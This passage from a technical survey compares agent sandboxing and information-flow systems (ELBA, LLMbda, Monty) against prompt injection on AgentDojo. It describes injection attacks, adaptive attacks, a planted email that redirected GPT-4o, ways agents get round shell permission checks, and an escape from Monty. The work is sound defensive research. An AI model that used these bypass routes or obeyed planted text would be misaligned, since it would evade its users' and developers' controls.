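Unlike TACIT's wrapper for secrets, `Trusted` must not have a `map` function, because a program could use it to replace a genuine entry with a made-up one that keeps the `Trusted` mark. TACIT's wrapper can have `map` because the result of any computation on a secret stays secret. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, note the same restriction for labelled values when labels record trust as well as secrecy.

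Zhou and colleagues tested the library on 100 tasks in which the agent had to produce a file of citations on a computer science topic. They counted a citation as fabricated if its authors, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) were wrong. Both ELBA and an ordinary agent with a web search tool used Claude Sonnet 5.

| Agent | Citations | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with web search | 1,002 | 19 (1.9%) |
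| ELBA | 925 | 0 |

The ordinary agent also made about 4 times as many model calls and used 65 times as many input tokens. The types should produce a score of zero as long as DBLP's own records are correct. But the ordinary agent wrote its entries from search results and memory, so some of the improvement surely comes from using DBLP. An ordinary agent with the combined fetch-and-write tool would presumably have scored zero too. The experiment also didn't measure whether the citations were relevant, and an agent can fill a bibliography with genuine papers on the wrong subject without violating `BibIO`.

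### Closing the loopholes

Ordinary Haskell lets programs get around its types. The function `unsafePerformIO` has the type `IO a -> a`, which provides the way out that `IO` otherwise lacks. The documentation for GHC, the main Haskell compiler, calls it the "back door" into `IO`. With it, the calculator's program could delete the files and still have the type `Int`. Template Haskell, a feature that runs code during compilation, can reach hidden constructors, so a program could use it to make its own `Trusted` entries.

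Zhou and colleagues point to a restricted mode that excludes such features. According to the *Safe Haskell* chapter of GHC's manual, this mode forbids both loopholes and lets a program import only trusted modules. GHC trusts a module if it compiles in the restricted mode or if its author marks it `Trustworthy`, a claim that GHC doesn't check. ELBA's library presumably needs that mark, because a function with the type of `agent` can contact a model only through something like `unsafePerformIO`.

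The mode's future has been uncertain. In *Safe Haskell?*, Eisenberg (2021) wrote that he had started a proposal to remove it but changed his mind, because it needed renovation as part of a larger security overhaul. Several participants in a 2022 discussion on the Haskell community's forum, *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, still wanted to drop it. One complaint that matters for agents in particular is that GHC's developers have to mark each unsafe feature as forbidden. They overlooked `DerivingVia` until May 2021, so code in the restricted mode could use it before then.

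Even perfect types don't limit memory or processor time. A pure computation in a generated program can fill the computer's memory, so ELBA still needs a time limit and a sandbox.

### Subagents and the soundness theorem

A generated program can itself call an agent, which lets ELBA plan step by step instead of writing the whole program in advance as CaMeL does. For example, the bibliography agent can look at one result before it decides how to continue:

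```haskell
do hits  <- dblpSearch "differential privacy"
   entry <- dblpFetchBib (head hits)
   subagent "Refine the search or write the file"
            (show entry) :: BibIO ()
```

`subagent` is the version of the function that generated programs use. It starts a new model session that receives only the instructions and data in these two arguments. The last line must have the type `BibIO ()` because the whole block does, so the subagent's program has the same restrictions as its parent's. The parent can impose a stricter type, such as `Int`, but it can't relax the policy, because even if it requested an `IO` action, it couldn't run it inside `BibIO`.

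Zhou and colleagues prove that adding agents to a language in this way preserves its guarantees. Let *L* be the language without agents and *L*ₐ the same language with them. The *traces* of a program *e* are the possible sequences of tool calls with an observable side effect, and *P* is a property of these traces, such as "no file outside this folder changes". The theorem states that, for every type *t*:

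(∀*e* ∈ *L*: *e* has type *t* ⇒ *P*(traces(*e*))) ⇒ (∀*e* ∈ *L*ₐ: *e* has type *t* ⇒ *P*(traces(*e*)))

If a type guarantees a property for every ordinary program, it also guarantees that property for every program with agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the model, checks it and runs it. That program may call more agents, so each call has a limit on how deeply it can nest. The proof uses induction on this limit, starting at zero, where a call returns nothing.

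The theorem assumes that the check is correct, that the whole application is written in the host language, and that each model answer is a fixed function of the request. Model calls don't appear in the traces, so the theorem doesn't cover what the model's provider learns.

The theorem carries over the host language's guarantees and adds none of its own. If a type lets an agent email anyone, the theorem doesn't limit whom the agent and its subagents can email. It also doesn't cover the tools behind the types. In the AgentDojo tests, the tools were Python functions in another process, so Haskell couldn't check them, and the accuracy of their types depended on the people who connected them.

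### Access to files

For file access, Zhou and colleagues use a type called `RIO`. A program in `RIO` can't open a file by name. It needs a value of type `Path`, which is a capability for one folder and everything below it, and the operator `//` narrows this capability to a subfolder or a file:

```haskell
readRIO (root // "input.txt")         -- allowed
readRIO "/etc/passwd"                 -- type error
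readRIO (root // "../../etc/passwd")  -- fails at run time
```

The second line fails the type check because it gives `readRIO` text instead of a `Path`. The third line passes because the compiler doesn't interpret file names. When that line runs, `//` follows all links and stops the program because the resulting path is outside the folder.

Capabilities are ordinary values, so access can change during a run, whereas an operating system's sandbox usually confines a process to fixed folders. For example, a program could ask a subagent for a function of type `Path -> RIO String` and apply it to a single subfolder. The same method could control access to other things, such as all the files on one branch of a software project.

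Zhou and colleagues give two examples of how agents get around permission rules for shell commands. For a time in March 2026, Claude Code compared only the first part of a compound command with its list of forbidden commands, so anything after `&&` went unchecked. An agent can also start Python from the shell and use it to open a forbidden file. In `RIO`, the wording of a program does not affect what it can access.

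The ELBA paper argues that an agent doesn't need a separate interpreter because it already writes in a programming language. This is optimistic for programming assistants, which have to run a project's tests and build tools. A developer who adds a function to run them faces the same problem that TACIT has with external commands. The paper's experiments cover the bibliography and information flow but not file access, so it is unclear how well agents work under `RIO`.

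### Labels that rise as an agent reads

Types like `BibIO` can't express a rule such as "never send customer A's data to customer B", because the permitted calls depend on what the program has read. For such rules, ELBA uses LIO, a Haskell library that tracks information flow. Stefan and colleagues developed it long before language models wrote programs.

CaMeL tags each value separately. LIO instead keeps one *current label* for the whole running computation, which covers everything the program has read so far. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives the two rules, where *l* is the current label:

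reading data with label *d*: *l* becomes *l* ⊔ *d*  
writing to a place with label *e*: allowed only if *l* ⊑ *e*

The sign ⊔ combines two labels, and ⊑ means "may flow to". As with CaMeL's tags, combining labels adds sources and removes permitted readers. The label can therefore only rise, and a higher label permits fewer writes. If a program fetches a page from phony.com and then tries to write to a place that only the user may influence, LIO stops it with an error.

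LIO makes these checks while the program runs. The compiler checks that the program has a type like `DC ()`, where `DC` is the LIO monad with this kind of label. This ensures that the program can't avoid the label checks, but not that they will succeed. A program may therefore send one message and fail on the next.

A label that only rises soon becomes a nuisance, since one untrusted page restricts everything the agent does afterwards. LIO's function `toLabeled` solves this by running part of a program in a separate compartment, as *Cryptographically Secure Information Flow Control on Key-Value Stores* (2017) describes it:

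```haskell
do message <- toLabeled webLabel
                (subagent "Write a summary for Bob" url)
   sendDM bob message
```

The subagent's label rises when it fetches the web page. The main program receives the message sealed and labelled, and its own label does not change. It can pass the message to `sendDM`, which checks the label against the recipient. If the main program opens the message, its own label rises too.

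This resembles Willison's dual-model pattern, but a subagent in ELBA keeps its tools after reading untrusted data, and LIO checks each call against the new label. The subagent can therefore follow a link from one page to another, which CaMeL's quarantined model can't do because it can't call any tools. If the page contains an instruction to add an outsider to the company's workspace, a suitable policy blocks that call because the page is now among the call's sources.

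LIO also has a *clearance*, an upper limit on the label. A developer who starts one subagent per customer can set each clearance so that the subagent fails when it tries to read another customer's files. Clearance also helps with programs that reveal part of a secret by whether they ever finish. Stefan and colleagues exclude this leak from their guarantee, and TACIT's types don't prevent it either, but a program can't leak what its clearance keeps it from reading.

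### ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack suite

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack suite. ELBA's policy lowers an agent's privileges to those of the least trusted source it has read, an idea that goes back to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba. The attack figures below are averages over three wordings of the injections, with 105 runs each.

| Model | ELBA, with policy | CaMeL, with policy | ELBA, no policy | CaMeL, no policy |
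|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 21.9% | 83.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.8% | 28.3% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 23.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.0% | 22.5% | 74.6% | 53.7% |
| All four, no attack | 44.0% | 23.8% | 76.2% | 72.6% |

With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but it is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from ELBA's design. Without policies or attacks, ELBA completed 64 of 84 tasks and CaMeL 61, and for each model the difference could be chance. Adding policies reduced ELBA's total by 27 tasks and CaMeL's by 41. Each system had its own policies, and ELBA's developers wrote the ones for ELBA. A policy can allow more tasks because it separates harmful calls from harmless ones more precisely or because it is weaker, and the results don't show which happened here. Zhou and colleagues suggest standard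 policies that researchers could apply to every system, which would remove much of this uncertainty.

CaMeL's designers reported that their system completed 68.6% of the Slack cases with o4-mini, a much older model. That is close to the figures here without policies and far above those with policies, so the evaluations may have used different settings.

The suite is also small, with 21 user tasks. The attack runs repeat those tasks, and since no attack succeeded, they add little to the runs without attacks. AgentDojo's banking suite would be a useful second test because CaMeL's policies blocked genuine bills there, and ELBA's policy might well do the same.

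### Attacks that no longer work

Neither system let any standard injection through with any of the four models, even with policies off. Both systems keep planted text away from the main program in some way, so this result may not be due to the models alone. Still, AgentDojo's fixed texts can no longer show whether a policy adds any security for these models. The same texts succeeded against the unprotected agent in the *Kairos* tests.

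Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed even when the fixed texts fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which change how the prompt presents untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. An automated search for better wording raised the attacks' success rate to over 95% against both. One successful text claimed that an access policy required the agent to invite an outsider to Slack first.

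Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received data with the marker that begins AgentDojo's direct injections, ELBA removed the real task from its prompt and left only the data. The subagent then treated the attacker's text as its instructions. They ran each of the 105 pairs seven times, for 735 cases per model.

| Model | Injections resisted, no policy | Injections resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
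|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

ELBA's policy cut the share of successful injections against Opus 4.7 from 42% to zero. This is the best evidence for the policy, because the result no longer depends on whether a model recognises an attack. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and found no violation, since the policy permits opening that address as long as the request leaks no data.

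But the simulated attacker still pursued AgentDojo's five fixed goals. A real attacker could study the policy and look for harmful actions it allows, and a simulation of obedient subagents can't reveal such gaps.

The policy reduced the number of completed tasks by a third for Opus 4.7 and by 44% for Opus 4.8. Zhou and colleagues argue that a strict policy is still useful as a filter, because a product could ask the user about blocked calls and let everything else run. This works only if users make good decisions about the blocked calls.

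Haskell itself caused few problems. The models needed an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because a model repeatedly wrote code that didn't type-check. ELBA retries only after type errors, which occur before any of the program has run. It doesn't retry after an LIO error, which may explain some of the lost tasks. A model that learned why a call had failed might have found a permitted way to finish.

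ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because a model has to write a new program whenever the agent has read something and must choose its next step.

### The email task in ELBA

A developer could protect the email task in the same way as the bibliography. The library would define a `Contact` type with a hidden constructor, and only the user's address book could supply its values:

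```haskell
searchFiles :: String -> MailIO [File]
findContact :: String -> MailIO Contact
sendEmail   :: Contact -> File -> MailIO ()
```

The original program asks a quarantined model for Bob's address and gets text. `sendEmail` doesn't accept text, so ELBA rejects the program before the search runs and sends the error to the model that wrote it. That model would probably replace the step with `findContact "Bob"`. The new program never reads the notes, so the planted line has no effect, and Bob still gets his email. TACIT with a capability for sending mail also rejected the original program, but Bob didn't get the notes. ELBA's solution works only if the address book is trustworthy and contains exactly one Bob.

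If Bob's address appears only in the notes, the developer needs LIO. A subagent inside `toLabeled` reads the notes and returns a labelled address. The policy can then work as in CaMeL, where a rule about who may read the attachment allows the email to Bob and blocks one to an outsider.

LIO's single label makes this version harder to write. To pick the newest file, the main program has to read the files' dates. If the dates carry the labels of everyone who can edit the files, the main program's label rises in its second line, and the policy may block the email regardless of the address. CaMeL in its normal mode would tag only the chosen file. In ELBA, the model has to move the choice into a compartment too, or the developer has to label the dates separately.

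The calls to the made-up functions `most_recent` and `mark_as_sent` both fail the type check before any of the program runs, so the model can correct them. As with TACIT, the check covers one program at a time, so a subagent that starts after the email has gone out can still fail on a call to a made-up function.

The budget notes are a valid `File`, so they pass every check. But an ELBA agent can have a subagent read the notes and report whether they come from the meeting with Bob. Neither CaMeL's planner nor TACIT's agent can do this for itself. ELBA's types don't require this step, and the main program's label rises if it acts on the report.

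## The LLMbda calculus and what a proof about agents covers

ELBA's theorem carries over whatever its host language already guarantees. *The LLMbda Calculus* instead proves one specific guarantee for every program in a small language made for agents. Garby, Gordon and Sands mainly wanted to formalize CaMeL's design, since CaMeL's designers had described a security property without proving it. Costa and colleagues had proved guarantees for Fides, but only for one fixed agent loop.

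LLMbda has so few operations that a proof can cover each operation's rule and show that none lets information bypass the labels. A proof about all Python programs would have to cover hundreds of language features.

### Functions, labels and conversations

The language extends the *lambda calculus*, which the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. The lambda calculus has only three kinds of expression: variables, functions, and the application of a function to an argument. The function λ*x*. *x* + 1 adds one to its argument, so applying it to 5 replaces *x* with 5 and gives 6. Functions can also represent numbers and conditions, so the lambda calculus can express any computation, but nothing in it can send a message or change a file.

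LLMbda adds operations for talking to a model and for tracking information:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `@e` | Sends the value of `e` to the model as the next prompt and returns the answer |
| `fork e` | Runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, then goes back to the original |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation |
| `l : e` | Adds the label `l` to a value |
| `l ? e` | Tests whether a value's label stays within `l` |
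| `assert l e` | Continues only if the value's label stays within `l` |
| `endorse l e` | Marks an untrusted value as trusted |

An answer from `@` can be data or a function, so the agent and the code the model writes for it can be written in the same language. In the simplest version, a label is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A value with no label is trusted and public, and labels combine much as CaMeL's tags do.

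The conversation needs a label too, because the program can write to it and read from it like a memory. Suppose a program prompts the model to remember that *x* is false, then prompts it to set *x* to true only if a secret is true, and finally prompts it for *x*. When the secret is false, the program skips the second prompt, so that prompt can't add a label to the conversation, and the answer would look public although it reveals the secret. The interpreter therefore blocks any prompt sent from a branch that depends on a secret unless the conversation already carries the S label. This rule also blocks some harmless programs.

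### Noninterference

*Noninterference* is a property of pairs of runs. Run a program twice and change only the secret. If an outsider observes the same thing both times, the secret didn't influence it. For example, two programs read a secret salary and post a message in a public channel:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Secret salary | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Program A posts | "Saved" | "Saved" |
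| Program B posts | "Pay band 5" | "Pay band 6" |

Program A satisfies noninterference, but Program B violates it even though it never posts the salary itself. We can make the same comparison for trust by changing only the text of an untrusted email and checking whether a trusted action, such as sending a message with a trusted subject line, receives the same data.

The theorem generalises this to any label *k*. Two programs are indistinguishable at *k*, written *e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁, if they differ only in parts whose labels may not flow to *k*. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same conversation, the theorem is:

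If *e*₀ ∼ₖ *e*₁, and the programs finish with conversations *C*₀ and *C*₁ and values *V*₀ and *V*₁, then *C*₀ ∼ₖ *C*₁ and *V*₀ ∼ₖ *V*₁.

The paper's first version assumed such a model. The current version treats each answer as a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far, which is more realistic. Let *P*₀(*r*) and *P*₁(*r*) be the chances that the two programs finish with a result that looks like *r* to an observer at *k*. The proof constructs a third set of chances *Q*(*r*), which add up to at most 1, such that

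*P*₀(*r*) ≤ *Q*(*r*) and *P*₁(*r*) ≤ *Q*(*r*) for every *r*.

If both programs always finish, *P*₀ and *P*₁ each add up to 1, so both must equal *Q* and therefore each other.

The theorem ignores leaks through non-termination, which TACIT's types don't prevent either, but the proof does limit them. If the programs fail to finish with probabilities *d*₀ and *d*₁, then

½ Σ |*P*₀(*r*) − *P*₁(*r*)| ≤ ½ (*d*₀ + *d*₁).

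The exception matters in practice because a failed `assert` also counts as not finishing, so any call that a policy blocks can reveal something to a person who notices that no message arrived. The theorem also doesn't cover timing.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves, for another lambda calculus for agents, that a loop with a fixed maximum number of steps always ends, provided that every model and tool call returns. The calculus treats tools as functions that always return a result and leaves types for their effects to later work, so its results have little bearing on side effects.

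### Where a label stops a call

Garby, Gordon and Sands use LLMbda to write an ordinary tool-calling agent. The user asks it to find the sender's address in the latest email and send that person a meeting reminder. A record called the state holds the latest email, labelled U, and an empty queue for outgoing messages.

LLMbda has no types, but the agent uses a small set of monadic functions that resemble Haskell's. An action is a function that takes a state and returns an outcome together with a new state. The simplest action succeeds with a given value and leaves the state alone (the backslash stands for λ):

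```
let return = \x. \state. [[true, x], state]
```

`bind` chains two actions like Haskell's `>>=`, but skips the second if the first fails. `get_state` and `set_state` read and replace the state, and `prompt_llm` calls the model. Sending an email means returning a state with one more message in the queue.

The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives the model the goal, the two available tools and the permitted forms of answer. The conversation has no label yet.
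2. The model asks for the latest email.
3. The agent takes the email from the state and puts it in the next prompt. From here on, the conversation carries the label U, and so does every answer.
4. The model asks to send a message. The recipient, subject and body all carry U.

In a run with GPT-4o, the email had a planted postscript in which "Bob" reported a family emergency, and the agent sent a cancellation instead of a reminder. A stricter `send_email` would contain the line `assert ["S"] (subject + body)`, which accepts secret text but not untrusted text. The program would then stop at step 4, even without an attack, because the genuine reminder carries the same label.

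A model's answer can depend on anything in its context, so the calculus has to label the whole answer. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, proposes measuring how strongly each part of the input influences the output, which might allow finer labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands take the CaMeL route and keep untrusted text out of the main conversation. Their quarantined model needs only three lines:

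```
let quarantine = \prompt.
  let pair = fork (let _ = clear in @prompt) in
  pair.[1]
```

`fork` copies the conversation and `clear` empties the copy, so the model receives only the new prompt. After the model answers, `fork` restores the main conversation, which never contained the email, but the answer keeps its label.

The second version of the agent asks the model for a complete function before it reads the email. The function gets the address through `quarantine` and passes it to `send_email` with a fixed subject and body, which carry no label, so the check succeeds and the reminder goes out. By the theorem, no change to the email can alter a subject or body that passes this check. The recipient still carries the label U, but this policy doesn't check the recipient, so text planted in the email could redirect the reminder to another address.

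### Deliberate release

Strict noninterference would rule out many useful tasks, such as paying a bill found in a file. In information-flow research, making a secret public is called *declassification*, and treating untrusted data as trusted is called *endorsement*. LLMbda provides endorsement through `endorse`.

Endorsing data removes the guarantee about its trust but leaves secrecy intact. A second theorem proves the secrecy part for an observer who may see data of any trust level. `endorse` doesn't change what this observer can see, so secrets remain hidden however often a program uses it. The proof doesn't depend on which of the two properties a program relaxes, so it would also cover declassification, which relaxes secrecy and leaves the guarantee about trust intact.

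A program can't endorse anything from a branch that depends on untrusted data, because the result takes on the branch's label again. This stops code built from an attacker's text from endorsing its own results, unless an earlier endorsement has removed the label from that text. Garby, Gordon and Sands sketch two other versions but haven't proved what either guarantees. One is stricter and marks every endorsed value so that it can't be endorsed again. The other follows Fides in limiting how much information an answer can carry. It accepts only values from a fixed list of *n*, so each endorsement carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which rules out account numbers.

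Endorsement was tested with an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite. Randori first has the model practise on mock data, with payment tools that do nothing. The model then writes the final program, including any endorsements, before it sees real data. Each of the 144 pairs of user task and attack was run three times with each of GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5, and 2 of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both successes were on the same pair, in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the attacker's details just as it would have endorsed a real bill. Without `endorse`, the system blocks this attack, but it also fails genuine tasks of the same kind.

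The low attack rate is weak evidence that the labels work. In 97 of the 144 pairs, a program written for the user's task doesn't contain the calls that the attack needs, so writing the program first is usually enough to stop the attack. Even in the other 47 pairs, CaMeL without any policies resisted 138 of 141 attacks with MiMo-v2.5. It failed twice in the 97 easier pairs. When the model was told to read a file and follow its instructions, it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, which let the file's contents determine the calls.

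Randori also completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, which completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. The comparison favours Randori because its policies are deliberately less strict. For example, they require a scheduled payment to have a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

### What the proof leaves to others

The theorem holds even if the model misbehaves. Even if an attacker controlled every answer, a program without `endorse` would still have to pass the tools' checks. But those checks can allow harm, because constants in the program count as trusted, as in CaMeL. A compromised model could therefore write in the attacker's account number. A planted recipient also satisfies the rule for scheduled payments.

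Somebody also has to label data correctly where they enter the system. The published description of Randori's tools mentions an untrusted label only for the contents of files. Anyone who sends the user money can usually write the payment's subject line, and if nothing labels that line as untrusted, the system will trust any text an attacker plants there. The theorem would still hold, but it would not protect the user against that text.

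In the proof, tools are functions inside the program that take a state and return a new one. For the tests, a layer of Python code turned AgentDojo's simulated bank into an LLMbda record, ran the program, and copied the new state back. A real bank's state is outside the program, so the proof, like ELBA's, doesn't cover what real tools do. Garby, Gordon and Sands list this as a limitation.

The gap between the proof and the interpreter is unusually small. The first interpreter was about 4,000 lines of Python, written with Claude Code, and there was no proof that it followed the rules on paper. The current one is a function in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and the proofs are about that function. They rule out subtle mistakes in the rules for labels, such as treating an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserts it into a longer text.

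To handle the model's randomness, the interpreter looks up the model's answers in an imaginary book with an entry for every possible conversation. A further theorem shows that if the book is filled at random, each result has the probability that the rules assign to it. In the paper's example, the model flips a coin twice, with probability 0.3 of heads each time, and the program returns the number of heads, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09.

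A real model service may not behave as the proof assumes. If it keeps text from earlier conversations, `clear` no longer isolates anything, because the next answer can depend on text that the program has discarded. The proof also relies on Lean and on the code that contacts the service.

### The email task in LLMbda

As in CaMeL, a rule that requires a trusted recipient blocks Bob's address along with the attacker's, because both come from the notes. If the program endorses the address first, the rule allows both, as in the two successful banking attacks.

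LLMbda has no types, so it can't check the program's function calls as Scala and Haskell do. Randori's practice run may reveal made-up functions such as `most_recent` or `mark_as_sent` while the tools are harmless. But the model writes the final program after the practice run and could make up a function then.

Noninterference compares two runs of a program with each other, not with what the user wanted, so a program can satisfy the theorem and still choose the wrong file. If the program picks the newest file and the file dates are trusted, it chooses the budget notes in both runs, even when the text planted in them differs. The choice is wrong, but the attacker didn't influence it. A program that always sends Bob the same irrelevant file would also satisfy the theorem.

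But if an attacker had changed a file's date to get the budget notes sent, a policy that requires a trusted attachment would stop the email, provided the dates were labelled U. The choice of file would then depend on untrusted data, so the attachment would be labelled U too.

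## Monty and other interpreters that leave out direct access to the outside

A program in the LLMbda calculus can't open a file because the language has no operation for it. Monty applies the same idea to Python. Pydantic, a company known for its data-validation library, wrote this new interpreter in Rust and left out everything that gives access to files, the network or other programs. The *host*, the ordinary software that runs the interpreter, supplies every function that has a side effect.

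Monty has no labels or effect types, so it guarantees less than the systems in the earlier sections, but it requires little from developers and lets models write ordinary Python. Pydantic lists two outside users. FastMCP, a framework for MCP servers, runs its code mode on Monty by default, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, uses Monty in its own MCP server.

### What the interpreter includes

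Monty accepts only part of Python, though a larger part than Quasar or CaMeL. According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, it supports functions, simple classes, exceptions, pattern matching and asynchronous code. It rejects some other features, including the `del` statement and decorators on methods, before any code runs. Programs can import 32 standard library modules, most of them incomplete, but no third-party packages. Some modules, such as `socket` and `subprocess`, are left out on purpose because they would breach the sandbox. Others, such as `enum`, may not have been implemented yet.

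Rejecting a feature does little harm, because the model gets an error and can write something else. It is worse when Monty runs code differently from ordinary Python without raising an error. For example, a class in ordinary Python can define when its objects count as false in an `if`, but Monty ignores that definition and always treats them as true. A program could then take the wrong branch and make an external call that it shouldn't.

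Pydantic's *Security Model* describes three routes from a program to the outside, all closed until a developer opens them:

- functions that the host supplies
- host objects, of which the program can use only the attributes and methods on a list
- folders that the host makes available, for reading only if the developer wishes

Monty opens each such folder once and looks up every path from there, so a path containing `..` can't lead outside the folder, much as with ELBA's `Path` values.

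The clock and the random number generator are exceptions, because programs can use both by default. With a clock, a program could leak secrets through timing, as in TACIT. Developers can freeze the clock and fix the random seed, which also brings the internal code closer to pure.

### Pausing at an external call

When a program calls a function that it hasn't defined, Monty stops and gives the host a description of the call, with the function's name, its arguments and its position in the program. The host decides what to do, and Monty waits for the answer. In simplified form, a host that checks every call looks like this:

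```python
step = session.feed_start(program)
while not isinstance(step, MontyComplete):
    if policy_allows(step):
        answer = {"return_value": run_tool(step)}
    else:
        answer = {"exception": ValueError("refused")}
    step = step.resume(answer)
```

`policy_allows` and `run_tool` are placeholders for code that the developer writes. A refusal reaches the program as an ordinary Python error, so the program can catch it and try something else, whereas a refusal in Quasar ends the program. Monty can let programs recover from refusals because it runs statements in order, and calls overlap only where the program uses Python's asynchronous features to run them concurrently.

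A shorter method, `feed_run`, takes a list of functions and runs the whole loop automatically. It calls any function on the list with whatever arguments the program passes, so any checks must be inside the functions.

If the interpreter is correct, a program can affect the outside only through what the host supplies. Pydantic states the limit of this protection: "It cannot guarantee that what you handed it is safe." Host functions run with the full authority of the host process. For example, a function that fetches any web address gives the program unrestricted use of the network, even though the interpreter has no network code.

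Monty also doesn't limit the order of permitted calls or the flow of data between them. A program that may read the company's files and post messages can therefore read the salary list and post it. The host receives both calls, but nothing in the second shows that its text came from the first. A developer could have the host refuse all posts once the program has read anything confidential. This would be a crude version of the current label in ELBA, and it would also block harmless messages. Telling harmless messages from those that contain confidential data requires tags like CaMeL's, which Monty doesn't have.

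### Saving a paused program

A paused Monty program holds no open files or connections, so its entire state is in the interpreter's memory. The host can save this state as a few kilobytes and resume the program later, even on another machine. This is useful for approvals that take hours. For example, when the program stops at a payment, the host can store the state in a database, and nothing needs to keep running until somebody answers.

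Pydantic's *Snapshots* also suggests restoring one saved state into several sessions to explore different continuations. This is harmless for pure code, but each restored copy repeats any external calls that come after the saved point. If two servers restore a program that is waiting for approval to email Bob, and both receive the approval, Bob gets the email twice. Monty prevents a second answer to the same call only within one session, so the host has to record which saved states it has already used.

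When a program moves to a new session, Monty replaces its host objects with stand-ins whose methods don't work. A program that may wait overnight should therefore hold plain values, such as a file's identifier. Temporary file changes that Monty kept in memory are also lost in the move.

Upgrades can also make saved states unusable. Their format has changed several times, and newer versions are unable to load some older states. Pydantic's remedy is to rebuild the session by rerunning its earlier code, which repeats the side effects of earlier external calls unless the host has kept their results.

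Monty doesn't check who produced a saved state. An attacker who altered the stored bytes could change the program's resource limits or make it request other host functions, so Pydantic tells developers to use trusted storage or verify a cryptographic signature.

### Time and memory

Monty enforces its memory limit before it performs an operation. Pydantic's *Monty* gives the example of `'x' * 10**12`, a string of a trillion characters, which fails without using the memory. The time limit counts only the time that the interpreter spends running code, not the time it spends waiting for a tool or a human. The limit resets with each new piece of code in a session, so the host has to limit the total time. A separate limit on the number of pauses stops a program that keeps repeating a refused call.

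Monty's time and memory limits apply only if a developer sets them, and local installations have no overall deadline by default. After a program hits either limit, its memory may be corrupted. Pydantic advises discarding the session, but Monty doesn't do so automatically and may run the next piece of code without warning.

In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code test the version of Monty that was current in May 2026 and found that its limits appeared to work as advertised. This is modest support, because a model did the testing and Pydantic has since redesigned some of the limits.

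### Defects in the interpreter

Monty's guarantee depends on its interpreter, which is still new. In spring 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could break out of it. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that the challenge drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 IP addresses. In less than 48 hours, a security researcher escaped from the interpreter and read the target secret.

Two errors combined to make this possible. Monty sometimes released memory that a program was still using, and a small part of its code that bypasses Rust's usual memory checks relied on that never happening. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. Another researcher found a weakness in the contest's virtual file system. It wasn't enough to reach the secret, but Pydantic fixed it too.

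Hewitt considers it a credit to the design that more than a million attacks turned up only one serious flaw. But the number of attacks is weak evidence of security, because one person who understood the interpreter's memory management found the flaw in less than two days. Hewitt also acknowledged that the design still did not rule out the first kind of error by construction.

Prefect, the company behind FastMCP, helped fund a second contest because, it said, an escape from an embedded interpreter compromises the host. Monty's Python and JavaScript packages now run each session in a separate worker. On a server, this worker is a process that starts without the host's environment variables, where applications often keep their access keys. The process still has the same operating-system privileges as the application. It also serves up to 1,000 sessions in turn, so an attacker who takes it over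 could see other users' data. Developers can lower this limit to one session.

The project's labels suggest that it has matured quickly. Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* still called the interpreter experimental and "not ready for prime time". Pydantic (2026) classed version 1.7.0, released on 24 November 2026, as "Production/Stable". Two months earlier, Pydantic had been measuring a beta of version 1.0. The company chooses the label itself, and such rapid change gives outside researchers little time to study any one version. A continuous reward programme for reported flaws is probably a better sign of maturity. Pydantic's *Hack Monty* describes the contest's third round, which put Monty on the internet with no second sandbox behind it.

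### Containers and WebAssembly

Containers confine a whole process. The operating system gives the process its own view of the disk and network, and the process can run ordinary Python with any library. Developers can also compile CPython, the standard Python interpreter, to WebAssembly, a portable code format whose programs can reach only what their host provides.

Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* measures how long each option takes to start and then to run ten short commands:

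| Option | Python | New sandbox | Ten commands | Saving a paused program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | Partial | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms | Yes, a few kilobytes |
| CPython in WebAssembly | Almost full | 16 ms | 180 ms | No |
| Docker container | Full | 195 ms | 700 ms | Experimental |
| Hosted service | Full | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | On some services, hundreds of megabytes |

Pydantic ran these tests on its own product, and the set-up favours Monty. Monty's workers were already running, while the other options had to restart Python or repeat earlier commands because they keep no session between commands. The difference in speed is also less important because a model usually needs seconds to write the program, though it matters more to a service that runs thousands of small programs at once.

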